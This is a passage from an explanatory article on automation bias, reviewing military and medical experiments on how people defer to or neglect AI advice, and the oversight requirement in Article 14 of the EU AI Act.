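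Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and suggest that people could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That seems a little harsh. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been more accurate than they were, switching would have been the better choice. Their mistake was assuming without evidence that the robot was good at the task.

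People did respond to the difference between the two possible errors. Someone who thinks killing civilians is worse than letting enemies escape should want stronger evidence to change "civilians" to "enemies" than to change "enemies" to "civilians". In both experiments, the odds of people changing their identification were about 1.6 times as high when they had first said "enemies". For the decision to fire or hold back, the odds of a reversal were more than twice as high.

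No participant received advice from a human, so the experiments can't show whether people would have resisted human advice more. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures for identifying targets.

### Cockpits and missile batteries

People first worried about this kind of deference with much simpler machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were already writing about it in 1996.

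Researchers distinguish two errors that can follow from relying too much on an automated system. A pilot commits an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because the system wrongly reports a fire, and an error of omission by overlooking a real fire because no alarm sounded. Holbrook's robot always gave a verdict, so the experiments tested only errors of commission.

More reliable machines can make people worse at catching errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The more reliable aid can still be safer if it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose one aid is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and the operator catches half of its mistakes, so 15 get through. A better aid is wrong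 in only 2 cases, and she catches a tenth of its mistakes, so about 1.8 get through. An experiment that measured only how often people followed wrong advice would make the better aid look far worse, because she followed 90% of its wrong advice and only 50% of the other's.

Military accidents have involved both too much deference to automated systems and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

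### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, use such advice. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures in which some features were partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst recommended an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

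Participants changed 23% of their answers. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so they followed roughly 46% of the advice that contradicted them, a smaller share than in Holbrook's experiments. Many had little reason to insist on their own view, since the average practice score was 53%, hardly better than guessing.

The main result is that people's chance of changing an answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people with slightly more knowledge trust it too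 much, and experts know its limits.

The curve shows only the level of deference, but an appendix gives some evidence about discrimination. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The researchers also didn't assign background in AI at random, so people who know more about AI may use advice better for other reasons.

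Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed the AI in about 8% of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. (These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI.)

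The cadets also responded more than the public did to the advisor's description. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public changed 11% to 12% in both cases. Calibrated people would defer more to a better-tested advisor if the descriptions were accurate, but in this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

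Kahn and colleagues think that military education, which at West Point includes training in AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove this advantage, because five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. And the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

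The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of all rounds with AI advice. Only about half of that advice was correct, so taken literally, the figures would mean that people rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change, which makes it a poor measure of underreliance.

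### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments can test professionals on the kind of problem they face at work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

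| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger. Every doctor had taken the course and had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether bad advice was worse than none.

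More experienced clinicians seem better at resisting the AI's errors, at least when reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system a good record, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

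| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did far better than less experienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and no worse when it was right. So they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to listen to AI. Even so, they misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

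A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared how nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

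In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists classified 24 images, first alone and then with AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, the AI would have to be right more than 70% of the time to improve accuracy overall. Early-career and established dermatologists did not differ clearly in how much they improved.

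Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), junior radiologists changed 30% of their readings of brain scans after seeing a language model's diagnoses, and senior radiologists changed 21%. Across both groups, 81% of the changes corrected a mistake. Simply telling juniors to trust the AI less would have prevented some new errors, but it would also have prevented many more corrections.

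### Showing the reasoning

In one trial, presenting the advice in a certain way seemed to limit the harm. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI advice, and the others saw GPT-4's uncorrected diagnosis in one of three formats.

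| Format | AI's accuracy | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis | Improvement over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

(The ranges reflect whether the AI's explanation was itself right. Only the last improvement was statistically significant.)

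Radiologists who saw a list of five suggestions usually followed the first one, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a list makes people less likely to consider anything that isn't on it. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning overruled the AI in about 70% of the cases it got wrong, and they had the knowledge to notice when a step didn't fit the scan. The people in the experiments on everyday tasks who gained little from explanations often lacked that knowledge or didn't bother to use it.

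But radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without much explanation rejected wrong advice about as often. The step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote its reasoning out. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage in cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, although another analysis that adjusted for the AI's errors favoured it. GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format, so the figure for wrong advice depends heavily on those four cases.

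*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI diagnoses of rare blood diseases helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers from the models sharply reduced the benefit, and extra step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Good advice that goes to waste

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Some doctors with access may have rejected good answers, but others may have asked poor questions or none, so these scores don't directly measure underreliance.

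The radiology experiments mentioned earlier, which found that radiologists underweight AI, also show more precisely what goes wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. They varied whether each radiologist saw an AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

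The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, did. The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it, and only 16% considered it inaccurate. Predictions made with very high confidence improved diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse.

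Two mistakes together explain this pattern. The first is giving the AI's evidence too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Suppose a condition is equally likely to be present or absent. A radiologist puts the chance at 30%, and the AI, using independent evidence that she missed, puts it at 95%. Combining the two correctly gives 89%. If she gives the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves (measured in log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up), she arrives at only 65%. Automation neglect wastes part of the AI's help, but they prove that on its own it can't make her worse off than having no AI.

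The second mistake is correlation neglect, in which the radiologist ignores that the AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray as her own. Suppose she and the AI both estimate 70% because of the same faint shadow. The right answer is still 70%, but if she counts the shadow twice, she arrives at 84%. Even if she also gives the AI half weight, she gets 78%. When the AI is unsure, its prediction mostly repeats evidence she has already counted, which is why it can do harm.

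Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, as long as radiologists make these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more should go to a radiologist with AI help. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only the first mistake.

### What carries over to real work?

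Holbrook's participants gave in at a high rate, but that rate is probably a poor guide to how often trained drone crews would. The participants were students and online volunteers who had seconds to learn an unfamiliar task and no one to consult. However, the medical trials show that professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem, though they also leave out much of the context of a real decision.

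Trained staff can learn where a particular system fails. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists said that with use they learned an AI's typical errors and rechecked those findings more carefully. But staff can learn only from the errors they discover, and the interviews can't show how many went unnoticed.

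Procedures can protect against bad advice or build deference into the job. A hospital might require a doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. The Patriot crews, by contrast, made deference routine by leaving the system on automatic. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army orders operators to trust a system more than the system's accuracy warrants, the resulting errors don't come from the operators' bias.

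Colleagues can catch mistakes too. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) reports 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with an AI about a fracture. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. The count leaves out any fractures that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed. But a second opinion is worth less if both doctors have seen the same AI output. In the same study, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose partly because the radiologists became more accurate, but it may also have risen because they made the same mistakes.

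Legal responsibility is the hardest difference to assess, because none of these experiments varied it. A doctor who could be sued might check the AI's advice more thoroughly. She might also follow it against her own judgment, if she expects a court to ask why she overruled a system that turned out to be right.

The experiments also contain far more errors than a hospital would accept from a working system. Half of the robot's advice was random disagreement, and the doctors in Pakistan received three wrong recommendations out of six. Errors in working systems should be rarer and harm fewer patients. But if Lyell and Coiera's finding holds for modern AI, staff will be less likely to catch the errors that do occur.

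### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

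The rule does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which under the Act's original text include many medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a real version of Holbrook's robot.

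Awareness alone may not help much. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 also warns only about relying on AI too much. A radiologist who remembers that warning may become more suspicious of all of the AI's output, including the confident predictions that the radiologists in Agarwal's study already gave too little weight.
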